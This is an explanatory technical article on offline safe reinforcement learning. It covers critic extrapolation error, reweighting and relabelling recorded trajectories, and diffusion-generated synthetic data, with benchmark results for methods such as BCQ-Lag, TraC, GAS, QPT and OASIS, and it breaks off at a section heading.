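# Synthetic training data for safe reinforcement learning, and when it can be trusted

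## Learning safe behaviour from recorded data

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recordings, under a limit on harm, without trying anything out in the world. Engineers want it for cars, robots and industrial plant, where learning by trial and error can break things or hurt people. The result depends heavily on the recordings, which are often too few or come from reckless or timid behaviour. Some researchers repair the data before learning starts. They change how much each recording counts, or they train a generative model, most often a diffusion model, to produce synthetic recordings with less harm and more reward. Judging such data requires knowing how a learning algorithm uses recordings and why bad recordings do so much damage.

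### A robot on a circle

Reinforcement learning breaks a task into steps. At each step, the learner observes the current situation, called the *state*, and takes an *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state.

Ball-Circle, a simulated task that recurs throughout this literature, has all the parts. A ball-shaped robot rolls over flat ground. Its state is a list of eight numbers, among them its position (x, y) and its velocity (ẋ, ẏ), and its action is a pair of numbers. The *reward*, a number that measures success at each step, favours fast laps of a circle with radius ρ. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, a paper on generating safer training data, use this task and define its reward essentially as

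reward = (x·ẏ − y·ẋ) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − ρ|)

plus a term specific to each robot. The top of the fraction grows with the robot's speed around the centre, and the bottom grows with its distance from the circle. The *cost*, a separate number that measures harm, is 1 on every step that the robot spends beyond either of two boundary lines, one on the left and one on the right, and 0 otherwise. The lines cut across the circle. A full lap at top speed therefore earns the most reward and also runs up cost on both sides, while a safe policy has to flatten the lap.

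One recorded step (state, action, next state, reward and cost) is a *transition*, and a sequence of transitions is a *trajectory*, written τ. A trajectory's reward return R(τ) is the sum of its rewards, and its cost return C(τ) is the sum of its costs. An episode of Ball-Circle lasts 200 steps, and its cost return is the number of steps out of bounds.

The formal name for a task of this kind is a *constrained Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a cost function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards and costs count for less. Theoretical work usually discounts both returns, whereas the scores in experiments are plain sums. The problem is then to find the policy π that solves

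maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where E stands for the average over the trajectories that π produces and κ is the cost limit. With κ = 20, the ball may spend 20 of its 200 steps out of bounds.

A policy may have to meet the cost limit only *on average*, so it can still exceed the limit in individual episodes. If it keeps the ball inside the lines for nine episodes and leaves it outside for all 200 steps of the tenth, its average cost return is 20, which satisfies the limit. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue that a car that keeps its lane only on average can still cause a catastrophe. Their method adds the remaining cost budget to the state and applies a very large penalty for exceeding it. It aims to keep every episode within the limit.

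*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) calls the averaged limit a soft constraint and contrasts it with a hard constraint, which forbids a violation at any step. Some recent work uses the hard version. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit to zero, and since costs are never negative, the average can be zero only if every episode has zero cost. *OASIS* and the benchmark it uses keep the soft version, so "safe" in their results means safe on average.

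### Why a critic overrates actions absent from the data

Many algorithms for this problem rely on a *critic*, a learned estimate of the future reward or cost that follows an action. The usual way to train a critic takes a recorded transition and moves the estimate for its state and action toward the target

reward now + γ × (critic's estimate for the next state and the action the policy would take there)

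The target includes the critic's own estimate of the value of the action the policy would take in the next state. If the recordings include something close to that action there, training on those transitions helps correct the estimate. Otherwise, the neural network extrapolates from unlike inputs, and the update carries any error into the estimates for earlier steps.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this "extrapolation error". The critic can overestimate or underestimate the value of any single action, but the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick overestimated ones. A learner with access to the environment would correct such an estimate after trying the action and receiving less reward than the critic predicted, but an offline learner can't try the action.

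Their experiments with a simulated one-legged hopping robot show how serious this is. They trained two agents with the same standard algorithm on the same stream of transitions. The only difference was that the first agent chose the actions while the second just learned from the record, and the second did much worse in every trial. In another test, they gave a fresh agent a million transitions from an expert. The agent soon began to prefer actions that the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

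The same problem arises with cost, but in the opposite direction, because a policy optimised for low predicted cost favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that small errors that hardly matter in ordinary offline learning become important once cost has to stay below a threshold. Underestimating cost makes the penalty negligible, so the policy takes too much risk, while overestimating it makes the policy needlessly conservative.

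The common remedy is *behaviour regularisation*, which keeps the learned policy close to the *behaviour policy*, meaning the policy or mixture of policies that produced the recordings. Xue and colleagues write it as a second constraint beside the cost limit:

D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε

Here π_β is the behaviour policy, D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and ε is a small allowance. Other methods subtract a penalty proportional to this distance. For an environment with finitely many states and no randomness, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a policy can be evaluated without extrapolation error, whatever the reward function, exactly when every state–action pair it visits is in the data. They also proved that a version of Q-learning (the standard method for learning a critic) restricted to those pairs does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. These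 proofs don't cover robots with continuous states and noisy physics, for which the restriction is a heuristic with good experimental support.

### BCQ-Lag, a worked case

BCQ-Lag is a standard method of this type. It combines BCQ, Fujimoto and colleagues' method for keeping actions near the data, with a Lagrange multiplier that handles the cost limit. *OASIS* uses BCQ-Lag to train policies on synthetic data.

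BCQ first trains a small generative model, a conditional variational autoencoder, on the recorded states and actions. Given a state, this model produces actions of the kind that the recordings contain for similar states. To act, BCQ

1. draws ten candidate actions from the generative model;
2. adjusts each by a small amount, at most Φ, in the direction that a second network has learned will raise the critic's estimate;
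3. takes the candidate with the highest estimate.

The number of candidate actions and the size of Φ determine how far the policy can stray from the data. With one candidate and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the data, but with very many candidates and a large Φ, it becomes unrestricted Q-learning and has the problems just described. BCQ also trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates, which penalises states where they disagree.

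This version of BCQ knows only reward. To add the limit, one trains a cost critic in the same way as the reward critic and changes the goal of the policy to

maximise (expected reward) − λ × (expected cost − κ)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, sets how much cost counts against reward. At λ = 0.5, an action with one extra unit of expected cost must bring at least half a unit of extra reward to be worth taking. The algorithm raises λ while cost exceeds κ and lowers it while cost is under κ.

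Simple updates to λ tend to overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual rule only adds up past violations, so λ keeps climbing after the policy has begun to improve and stays high after the problem has gone. Violations and λ then rise and fall in turn. Their fix, borrowed from control engineering, also adjusts λ according to the current violation and how fast it is changing. In *OSRL*, the code library that Liu and colleagues released with their benchmark, the "Lag" in BCQ-Lag refers to this PID (proportional, integral, derivative) version.

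Stooke and colleagues could measure cost by running the current policy, but an offline learner has only the cost critic's estimate. If that estimate is too low, the controller holds the estimate at κ while the real cost settles above it.

### Simulators and scores

Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators. Bullet-Safety-Gym, built on the PyBullet physics engine, has four robots (ball, car, drone and ant) and two tasks, Circle and Run. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving forward quickly and is penalised for leaving a safe strip or breaking a speed limit. Episodes last between 100 and 500 steps. Safety-Gymnasium, built on the MuJoCo engine, has navigation tasks, in which a point or a car must reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards, and running tasks with a speed limit. Most of its episodes last 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues found that methods which stayed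 safe on Bullet-Safety-Gym's Circle tasks often failed on the almost identical ones in Safety-Gymnasium, and they suspect the longer episodes are the reason.

Their collection of recordings, DSRL, covers these two simulators and the driving simulator MetaDrive, with more than 75,000 trajectories over 38 tasks. It remains the usual benchmark. *GAS* (2026) follows its reward and cost definitions, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) runs all its experiments on it. For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues let safe-learning algorithms practise in the simulator under many different cost limits, kept the trajectories, and removed some where they were densely clustered. The resulting data are likely to be more varied than a real machine's logs, so researchers who want to study bad data have to degrade the collection deliberately.

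Two scores recur in the results. In *OASIS* they are

normalised reward = (policy's reward return) / (best reward return in the data)

normalised cost = (policy's cost return) / κ

and a policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is 1 or below. A normalised cost of 2.62 on Ball-Circle with κ = 20 means that the ball spends about 52 of its 200 steps out of bounds. A normalised reward of 1 is usually out of reach for a safe policy, because the best return in the data tends to come from a trajectory that broke the limit.

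Cost scores from different papers are fairly comparable if κ is the same, but reward scores are not. Liu and colleagues, like *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), subtract the worst return before dividing by the range from worst to best, so their scores can fall below zero. They also fix the worst and best returns once per task, so that trimming a dataset does not shift the scale. The cost limit already applies to an average, and both *OASIS* and the benchmark average again over three training runs, so the mean cost can be under 1 even when one run went well over.

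### When the recordings are bad

Behaviour regularisation assumes that the data are worth staying close to. Xu and colleagues recognised early that this is a problem when the recordings mix safe and unsafe behaviour. A policy that matches them will sometimes take the unsafe actions, so it can be impossible to stay close to the data and also meet the cost limit. Discarding the unsafe recordings also removes many of the high-reward transitions. A good policy needs to combine parts of both kinds of recording, such as the fast stretch of a reckless lap followed by the turn from a careful one.

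Yao and colleagues call the general problem *safe dataset mismatch*, meaning the gap between the behaviour in the data and the best behaviour within the cost limit. It is easiest to see on a plot in which each recorded trajectory is a dot, with its cost return on the horizontal axis and its reward return on the vertical axis. A vertical line at κ marks the cost limit. The best safe policy, π*, has the highest reward return that any policy can achieve on or to the left of that line.

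- A *tempting* policy has a higher expected reward return than π*. Since nothing within the limit beats π*, such a policy must break the limit. A tempting dataset is one that tempting policies dominate, and most of its dots lie high and to the right of the line, with few in the upper left where a good safe policy would be.
- A *conservative* policy has both a lower expected reward return and a lower expected cost return than π*. In a conservative dataset the dots crowd into the lower left.

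A policy that stays close to its data will violate the safety constraints if the data is tempting and earn little reward if the data is conservative. Neither category covers behaviour that both violates the constraints and earns little reward. Such data is also bad, but maximising reward gives a learner little incentive to copy it.

The plot can mislead when results depend heavily on chance. Liu and colleagues note that in Safety-Gymnasium's goal-reaching tasks, a random start sometimes leaves a clear path to the goal, and the trajectory lands in the upper left with high reward and no cost. Each dot is a single episode, and the same policy may do much worse from the next start. The definitions above concern expected returns, which cannot be read from a single dot. Bullet-Safety-Gym has much less randomness, and there the upper edge of the cloud rises steadily with cost.

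The table shows how much harm the mismatch does in practice. It gives normalised costs for BCQ-Lag and for plain imitation, which copies the recorded actions and ignores both reward and cost. The full-data columns come from Liu and colleagues, who averaged over limits of 10, 20 and 40. The tempting-data columns come from Yao and colleagues, who removed all but a few safe trajectories and set κ = 20.

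| Task | Imitation, full data | BCQ-Lag, full data | Imitation, tempting data | BCQ-Lag, tempting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Run | 5.08 | 3.91 | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| Car-Run | 0.33 | 0.15 | 1.50 | 2.31 |
| Drone-Run | 2.13 | 5.54 | 3.48 | 5.19 |
| Ball-Circle | 4.71 | 2.36 | 2.53 | 2.62 |
| Car-Circle | 3.74 | 1.89 | 3.39 | 3.25 |
| Drone-Circle | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.29 | 3.90 |

BCQ-Lag breaks the limit on all six tempting datasets. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the pull toward an unsafe behaviour policy. The results fit this explanation, because BCQ-Lag is safe in only one of the twelve cases, the full Car-Run data, which is also the only case where imitation is safe.

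But BCQ-Lag was already over the limit on five of the six full datasets in the table. With tempting data it did slightly better on one task and clearly better on another, although small gaps are meaningless because the limits differ, and the Car-Run result on tempting data varied enormously between training runs. Imitating the "full" data is unsafe on most of these tasks, so they are not a model of good behaviour. Faulty cost estimates, which Liu and colleagues blame for the erratic results of methods like BCQ-Lag, could also account for part of the excess cost. Unsafe data does not always lead to unsafe behaviour. On a speed-limited walking task in the same benchmark, imitation scored a cost of 3.88 and BCQ-Lag only 0.17.

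A cleaner test changes only the data. Liu and colleagues made a tempting version of each dataset by deleting the higher-reward half of the low-cost trajectories, and a low-reward version by deleting the higher-reward half of the high-cost ones. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, the tempting versions usually led to policies with high reward and high cost, while the low-reward versions tended to reduce cost. So the composition of the data affects safety, though other factors do too.

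Because BCQ-Lag stays close to the data it learns from, a natural way to change its behaviour is to change that data, which is called *distribution shaping*. If the recordings contain enough good trajectories, giving those more weight may work. Otherwise, researchers have to generate new ones, usually with a diffusion model.

### How a diffusion model makes new data

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples and then produces new examples by starting from noise alone. Take a stretch of 32 consecutive states from Ball-Circle, the length that Yao and colleagues use. At eight numbers per state it is a list of 256 numbers; call it x₀. The training procedure spoils this list in K small steps (20 in their main experiments), each of which shrinks it slightly and adds random noise from a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution:

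xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) · xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ · (fresh noise)

The numbers βₖ are fixed in advance. The shrinking offsets the added noise, so the overall spread stays about constant. By the last step, hardly anything of the original path remains.

Because a sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, one can jump straight to any step k:

xₖ = √ᾱₖ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε, where ᾱₖ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₖ)

Here ε is a single draw of noise. Training repeats a simple exercise many times over. Pick a recorded stretch and a random step k, draw ε, compute xₖ, and have a neural network predict ε from xₖ and k. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction, written ε̂:

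loss = ‖ε − ε̂(xₖ, k)‖²

Many combinations of path and noise could have produced the same xₖ, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their noise. Removing some of this average noise moves xₖ toward places where real trajectories are common. −ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱₖ) estimates the *score*, the gradient of the log probability density of the noisy data, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. Error bounds for diffusion models usually start from the accuracy of this estimate.

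To produce a new trajectory, the sampler draws 256 numbers of pure noise, x_K, and works backwards. In the standard version each step is

xₖ₋₁ = (xₖ − (βₖ / √(1 − ᾱₖ)) · ε̂(xₖ, k)) / √(1 − βₖ) + (a little fresh noise)

with no fresh noise on the final step. The gradual approach matters. Near the start, xₖ is compatible with wide laps, flattened laps and everything between, and removing all the predicted noise at once would give a blurred average of them that no robot ever followed. Small steps settle the broad shape of the path first and its details later. The random starting point and the fresh noise along the way make each run come out different.

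This procedure does not use reward or cost, so a diffusion model trained on reckless laps will generate them about as often as they appear in its training data, unless something steers it away from them.

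## Reweighting and relabelling the recorded trajectories

The easiest way to reshape a dataset is to change how much each recording counts, without changing the recordings themselves. A learning algorithm normally draws transitions from the data with equal probability. If it draws transitions from good trajectories three times as often, the policy learns as though the dataset contained three copies of them. Multiplying their part of the training loss by three has the same effect on average.

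Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, start from the usual behaviour-regularised objective and add a weight w(s, a) for each recorded state and action:

maximise J(π) − b · E[w(s, a) · deviation(s, a)]

J(π) is the policy's estimated return, E is the average over the recorded data, and b sets the strength of the regularisation. The deviation measures how far the policy's choice in state s is from the recorded action a. Larger weights on good transitions keep the policy close to the recorded actions there and leave it freer elsewhere. Weighting J(π) as well worked better in their experiments. They suspect that otherwise the policy exploits actions whose value is overestimated in states where the weight is low. For safe learning, Yao and colleagues weight the entire objective, including the cost term with its multiplier λ.

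### Weighting trajectories by return

An obvious basis for the weights is the return of each trajectory. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, use

wᵢ = exp(Gᵢ / α) / Σⱼ exp(Gⱼ / α)

where Gᵢ is the reward return of trajectory i, rescaled so that the worst trajectory in the dataset has 0 and the best has 1. These weights maximise

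Σ wᵢGᵢ − α Σ wᵢ log wᵢ

which is the average return plus a bonus for spreading the weight over many trajectories. The temperature α sets the size of the bonus. At α = 0.1, the best trajectory counts about 150 times as much as one halfway up the scale. As α approaches zero, all the weight moves to the single best trajectory, and a very large α brings back equal weights.

For a regularised algorithm, reweighting the trajectories has the same effect as changing the behaviour policy. The new policy's expected return is the weighted average of the returns of the policies that produced the trajectories. But a trajectory's return is an exact measure of its policy's quality only if chance plays no part. In the goal-reaching tasks where a random start sometimes leaves a clear path, weighting by return favours trajectories with lucky starts. Hong and colleagues therefore also tried weighting by the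 return minus the return predicted from the data for the same starting state. This corrects for a lucky start, but not for luck later in the episode.

They tested the weights on simulated walking and running robots, using datasets in which only 1, 5, 10 or 50% of the trajectories came from a competent policy and the rest from random actions. With 5 to 10% competent trajectories, weighted training generally matched the same algorithms trained with equal weights on purely expert data. Keeping only the top tenth of trajectories worked less well than weighting, and with 1% competent data it did worse than equal weighting. On 30 standard datasets, where good trajectories are more common, the weights made little difference.

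### Weighting single transitions

A trajectory's return is only comparable with others if the recording covers a whole episode. Driving logs, for instance, may start anywhere and stop before the car arrives. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* avoids this requirement by learning a weight for each transition. It treats the weight as a density ratio,

w(s, a) = D_w(s, a) / D(s, a)

where D is the distribution of states and actions in the recorded data and D_w is the distribution in an imaginary better dataset. Neural networks learn w by maximising

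E[w(s, a) · r(s, a) − λ_F · (w(s′) − w(s, a))²] − λ_K · KL(D_w ‖ D)

The first term moves weight toward transitions with high reward. On its own, it would favour the moment when a robot collects its reward over the steps that led to it. The squared term prevents this by penalising differences between a transition's weight and the weight of the state s′ it leads to. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance between the imaginary dataset and the real one, and keeps the weight from piling up on a few rare transitions. Training alternates between updating the weights on a batch of transitions and updating the policy with those weights.

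The tests covered 72 mixed datasets. When all the trajectories started from similar states, density-ratio weights beat equal weights but, on their own, did not beat the simpler trajectory weights. When starting states and trajectory lengths varied widely, density-ratio weights did better, because trajectory weights favoured episodes that happened to start near the goal. Combining the two worked best in those cases. The method has no theoretical guarantee, and the squared term only approximately enforces consistency between successive steps.

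### Adding cost, and the limit of coverage

Neither kind of weight takes account of cost. On a tempting dataset, weighting by reward alone would give even more influence to the reckless trajectories. Yao and colleagues therefore tried weights that depend on both returns:

w(τ) ∝ exp(α₁R(τ)² + α₂(C(τ) − κ)²), with α₁ = α₂ = 1

Reweighting reportedly worked when the data covered the full range of behaviour but failed on tempting data, which lacked the trajectories that reweighting needed.

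In the July 2024 preprint, the formula has a plus sign before the cost term, so a trajectory's weight increases as its cost moves away from the limit in either direction. With κ = 20 and equal rewards, a trajectory with a cost of 60 gets more weight than one with a cost of 0, and one with a cost exactly at the limit gets the least. A minus sign would favour costs near the limit. The plus sign seems likely to be a misprint, because it makes the reported success on full data hard to explain. If the experiment did use it, the failure on tempting data is weaker evidence against reweighting, because the weights would have favoured high-cost trajectories.

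A small calculation shows the limit of coverage without relying on that experiment. Suppose a dataset has reckless runs with reward 100 and cost 60, and timid runs with reward 20 and cost 0, and κ is 20. If reckless runs make up a share p of the weighted data, then

average reward = 20 + 80p and average cost = 60p

Under the cost limit, p can be at most one third, and at that value the average reward is about 47. A policy that reproduces this mixture satisfies the limit on average, but one in three of its episodes has a cost three times the limit.

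Now suppose the robot could also complete a run with reward 70 and cost 15, but nobody recorded one. Mixtures of the recorded runs with the same average cost earn only 40. No choice of weights can add the missing run to the data, because the reweighted density is w(s, a) · D(s, a), which is zero wherever D is zero.

A learner with a critic can do somewhat better by joining parts of different runs, which researchers call *stitching*, but the runs have to pass through a common state. If a ball reaches the boundary at high speed, the learner needs an example of braking from that speed, and cautious runs never go that fast. Trajectory weights are also coarse in such cases, because each weight raises or lowers the influence of a run's useful and harmful parts together.

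When the data contains a few good runs, weighting can raise their influence, but the policy then trains repeatedly on the same few examples, which may show how to behave in only a small part of the task.

### Sorting trajectories into good and bad

The simplest use of the cost limit is to delete every trajectory that exceeds it and imitate the rest. In the example, this leaves only the timid runs. The deleted runs still contain information about what to avoid, and Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, use them as negative examples. Their method, TraC, has four steps:

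1. Train a reference policy, π_ref, to imitate the whole dataset.
2. Separate the trajectories that meet the cost limit from those that exceed it, and rank the safe ones by reward.
3. Label the top x% of the safe trajectories desirable. Label the bottom y% of them, and all the unsafe ones, undesirable.
4. Train the policy to make desirable trajectories more likely than they are under π_ref and undesirable ones less likely.

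Desirable trajectories and undesirable safe ones get weights between 0.5 and 1. The weight increases with reward for the desirable trajectories and decreases with reward for the undesirable safe ones. Every unsafe trajectory gets a weight of 1, however far it exceeded the limit.

For the last step, each trajectory gets the score

ψ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ · α · log(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ))

which is positive if the policy tends to give the recorded actions a higher probability than the reference policy does. A sigmoid function σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which the method treats as the probability that the trajectory is desirable. The loss is −log σ(ψ) for a desirable trajectory and −log(1 − σ(ψ)) for an undesirable one, each multiplied by its weight and by a factor that balances the two sets. Simply minimising the log probability of bad actions would be unstable, because a logarithm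 has no lower bound. Here the push against a bad trajectory fades once its score is low enough. The method needs no critic and no Lagrange multiplier.

Gong and colleagues tested it on all 38 tasks of the DSRL benchmark, with three cost limits per task. The table gives the average normalised reward, then the average normalised cost.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
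| Imitation, all trajectories | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| Imitation, safe trajectories only | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| TraC | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.55 |

Deleting the unsafe trajectories is enough to bring the average cost under the limit in all three simulators, so a good part of the safety comes from this crude step. TraC mostly adds reward, especially in MetaDrive, where it nearly triples the reward at about the same cost.

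In tests on three tasks, training on both sets gave the best results. With only the undesirable set, the policy usually earned very little reward and sometimes incurred very high costs, because examples of what to avoid do not show what to do instead. Without the reference policy's initial training on the data, average reward in Bullet-Safety-Gym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71.

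TraC still depends on what the safe trajectories contain. "Desirable" means the best of the recorded safe runs, which in the example above is a timid run. The label also applies to the whole trajectory, so if a lap goes out of bounds for its last 30 steps, the careful driving before them is labelled undesirable too.

### Policies that take a target as input

Relabelling leaves the recorded states and actions alone and changes the numbers attached to them. It matters most for policies that take a desired outcome as an input. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a 2023 method from the group behind the DSRL benchmark, is the standard example. It attaches two labels to every recorded step t:

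Rₜ = rₜ + … + r_T and Cₜ = cₜ + … + c_T

These *returns-to-go* are the reward and cost that the trajectory accumulated from that step to its end. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, learns to predict the recorded action from the state, the two labels and a few earlier steps. To use the policy, a user enters a target reward and a target cost. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost just received from these targets, and the policy uses the remaining amounts to choose its next action. The user can therefore change the cost limit by entering a different target, whereas BCQ-Lag would have to be retrained.

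Problems arise when the two targets conflict. In the example, no recorded run matches a request for reward 100 at cost 20. The reward target is closer to the labels of reckless runs, the cost target is closer to those of timid ones, and the training does not determine which target should take priority.

CDT's remedy is to add trajectories with altered labels. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it. For an unreachable target pair (ρ, κ), this version finds τ*, the recorded trajectory with the highest reward among those that meet the cost limit. It then copies τ*, keeping the states and actions the same, and adds ρ − R(τ*) to every reward label and κ − C(τ*) to every cost label.

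### What a false label teaches

For the request of reward 100 at cost 20, τ* is a run with reward 20 and cost 0. Its copy starts with the labels 100 and 20. After the last step, the labels are 80 for reward and 20 for cost, whereas true labels would both be zero.

The label is false as a description of the run, because those actions earn 20, not 100, but it teaches the policy to put the cost limit ahead of the requested reward. When the request is out of reach, the policy learns to behave like the best safe recording, but it learns nothing about how to earn more. If a run with reward 70 and cost 15 is possible but absent from the data, relabelling trains the policy to drive timidly when that run is requested. *GAS* argues that CDT's altered labels misdescribe the trajectory and so make the policy worse both at earning reward and at meeting the limit.

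The altered label can only overstate the cost of the run, because τ* meets the limit and so κ − C(τ*) is never negative. Understating the cost would be dangerous, since a label of 20 on a run that cost 60 would train the policy to behave recklessly when asked for low cost. Accurate labels can have the same effect when chance is involved, because a reckless run that happened to avoid every hazard has a true cost of zero.

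Hu and colleagues measured the effect of relabelling on two tasks with a cost limit of 10. For a simulated hopping robot with a speed limit, adding the relabelled trajectories to a plain transformer policy raised the reward from 0.04 to 0.54 and cut the cost from 1.49 to 0.65. On a hard driving task in dense traffic, the reward rose only from 0.37 to 0.40 and the cost fell only from 1.00 to 0.94.

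### GAS: labels for parts of a trajectory

Labels that total reward and cost to the end of an episode make it hard to identify good stretches within bad runs. If a ball moves quickly and safely for 40 steps and later leaves the safe area, the cost labels on the good steps include the later violation. *GAS* (Goal-Assisted Stitching) therefore adds labels for shorter windows, so each recorded step has separate reward and cost totals for the next 10 steps, the next 40, and so on.

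It also alters the targets, but in a more limited way than CDT. For a segment with true reward R and true cost C, it draws a reward target within 10% of R and a cost target between C and the highest cost for the task. As in CDT, the cost target is never below the true cost. Two *goal functions* take these targets as inputs and learn to predict the best reward that the data supports within the cost target, and the cost that goes with it. Only the inputs are altered, so the functions still learn to predict true returns.

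To estimate the best reward, GAS uses *expectile regression*, a form of averaging that gives more weight to high outcomes. At the paper's setting of 0.8, returns above the current estimate count four times as much as returns below it. Taking the maximum would be simpler but would make the estimate depend on the luckiest segment in the data. The policy then learns by weighted imitation of the recorded actions. An action has weight 0.8 if its segment reached the estimated best reward and 0.2 if it fell short, but zero if the predicted cost is not below the target.

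The comparison with CDT covers 12 tasks, with tight limits at 10, 20 and 30% of the highest recorded cost. On average over those limits, GAS was safe on all 12 tasks, while CDT exceeded the limit on eight. On the eight of the 12 tasks that come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, GAS and CDT earned nearly equal rewards (0.66 and 0.67), but their average costs were 0.67 and 1.12. With loose limits of 70 to 90%, both were safe on average in Bullet-Safety-Gym, and GAS earned a higher reward, 0.86 against 0.80.

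In further tests, GAS stayed safe only for a narrow range of requested rewards when it was trained without altered targets, and it broke tight limits without the shorter windows. With the expectile setting at 0.99, close to a plain maximum, GAS became unsafe on Drone-Run, as one would expect if lucky segments misled it.

GAS also reweights its data. By default, half of its training samples come from transitions whose reward is in the top 10% for their level of cost. In a test on Drone-Circle, changing this share affected learning speed more than final performance. This would be expected if the dataset already contained a wide range of behaviour, leaving little for reweighting to correct.

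### Adding critics to the transformer

The Q-learning Penalized Transformer (QPT) combines a policy like CDT's with the critics that CDT avoids. It trains one critic for reward and one for cost, and the policy minimises

imitation loss − α₁ × (predicted reward) + α₂ × (predicted cost)

The imitation loss keeps actions near the data, while the critics favour actions with better predicted consequences. In use, the policy proposes actions for several pairs of targets at once. The program discards any action whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining cost target, then takes the one with the highest predicted reward from the rest. The user does not have to search for a workable target by hand, but safety then depends on the accuracy of the cost critic.

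With a cost limit of 10, QPT was the only method in Hu and colleagues' comparison to stay safe on all 38 benchmark tasks. In MetaDrive, its average reward was 0.71, against 0.42 for CDT. In Safety-Gymnasium, CDT's average reward was higher, at 0.51 against 0.42, but its average cost was 2.73, against 0.69 for QPT. CDT had come much closer to the limit in Gong and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium tests, with a cost of 1.06 averaged over three limits.

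Two details weaken this record. On the two tasks in which a car must press buttons, QPT's normalised rewards were −0.15 and −0.33, below that of the lowest-reward trajectory in the data. Imitating only the safe trajectories gave higher reward and lower cost on both tasks. Hu and colleagues also used simulator results to choose which configuration to report, taking the one with the highest reward among those that met the limit, which an engineer with only recordings can't do.

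More elaborate labels and critics make better use of the recordings, but they are still limited by what the recordings cover. The *GAS* paper acknowledges that its method selects better segments of safe data but does not combine safe and unsafe trajectories into new safe ones. QPT's critics can favour such combinations, but its imitation loss ties it to recorded actions, and its critics are least reliable where recordings are missing. If no recording shows the ball braking from high speed at the boundary, that transition has to come from another source, such as a generative model.

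## Generating trajectories to a chosen cost and reward

OASIS, short for "conditional distribution shaping", fills gaps in the recordings with a diffusion model that takes a cost and a reward as inputs. A user who wants fast but careful laps enters a low cost and a fairly high reward, and the model generates short sequences of states to match. Other networks turn these sequences into complete transitions, and BCQ-Lag trains a policy on them as if a robot had recorded them. Policies trained this way stayed within the cost limit on all six tempting datasets where BCQ-Lag exceeded it without the generated data. The quality of the generated data depends on the networks that produce them.

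### From recordings to synthetic transitions

Yao and colleagues first cut the recorded trajectories into stretches of 32 consecutive states. They label each stretch with a pair of numbers, y = [C, R], the cost and the reward that the robot accumulated over it. The diffusion model then learns to remove noise in the usual way, except that its network also receives the labels:

loss = ‖ε − ε̂(xₖ, y, k)‖²

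For a random quarter of the training examples, the program replaces the cost and reward labels with a blank, written ∅. One network thus learns to predict the noise in a stretch both with and without these labels, and generation requires both kinds of prediction.

Three more networks learn from the same recordings. An *inverse dynamics model*, f̂(s, s′), predicts the action that takes the robot from state s to state s′. A reward model, r̂(s, a, s′), predicts the reward of a single step, and a cost model, ĉ(s, a, s′), predicts its cost.

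To generate data for Ball-Circle, the program

1. picks a recorded state at random as the start;
2. fills the other 31 places with noise, which takes 248 random numbers;
3. sets a target, consisting of a cost Ĉ and a reward R̂;
4. removes the noise in 20 steps, steering toward the target and putting the recorded start state back each time;
5. splits the finished stretch into 31 pairs of successive states, uses the inverse dynamics model to fill in the action for each pair, and uses the other two models to add the reward and the cost.

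Each stretch yields 31 transitions. Yao and colleagues generate stretches for three cost targets, so that the new dataset covers a range of behaviour, and then train BCQ-Lag on it. According to their code page, the cost limit for this training is again 20. Training the generator took about four hours on their server, and training the policy took another hour and a half.

A separate model produces the actions because they are harder for the diffusion model to generate than positions and velocities, which change smoothly from step to step, while motor commands can jump. The diffusion model generates the whole stretch at once because predicting one state after another makes each small error part of the input for the next prediction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They found that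 errors grew with the length of the stretch under step-by-step prediction and stayed smaller when a diffusion model produced all the steps together.

### Steering with two noise predictions

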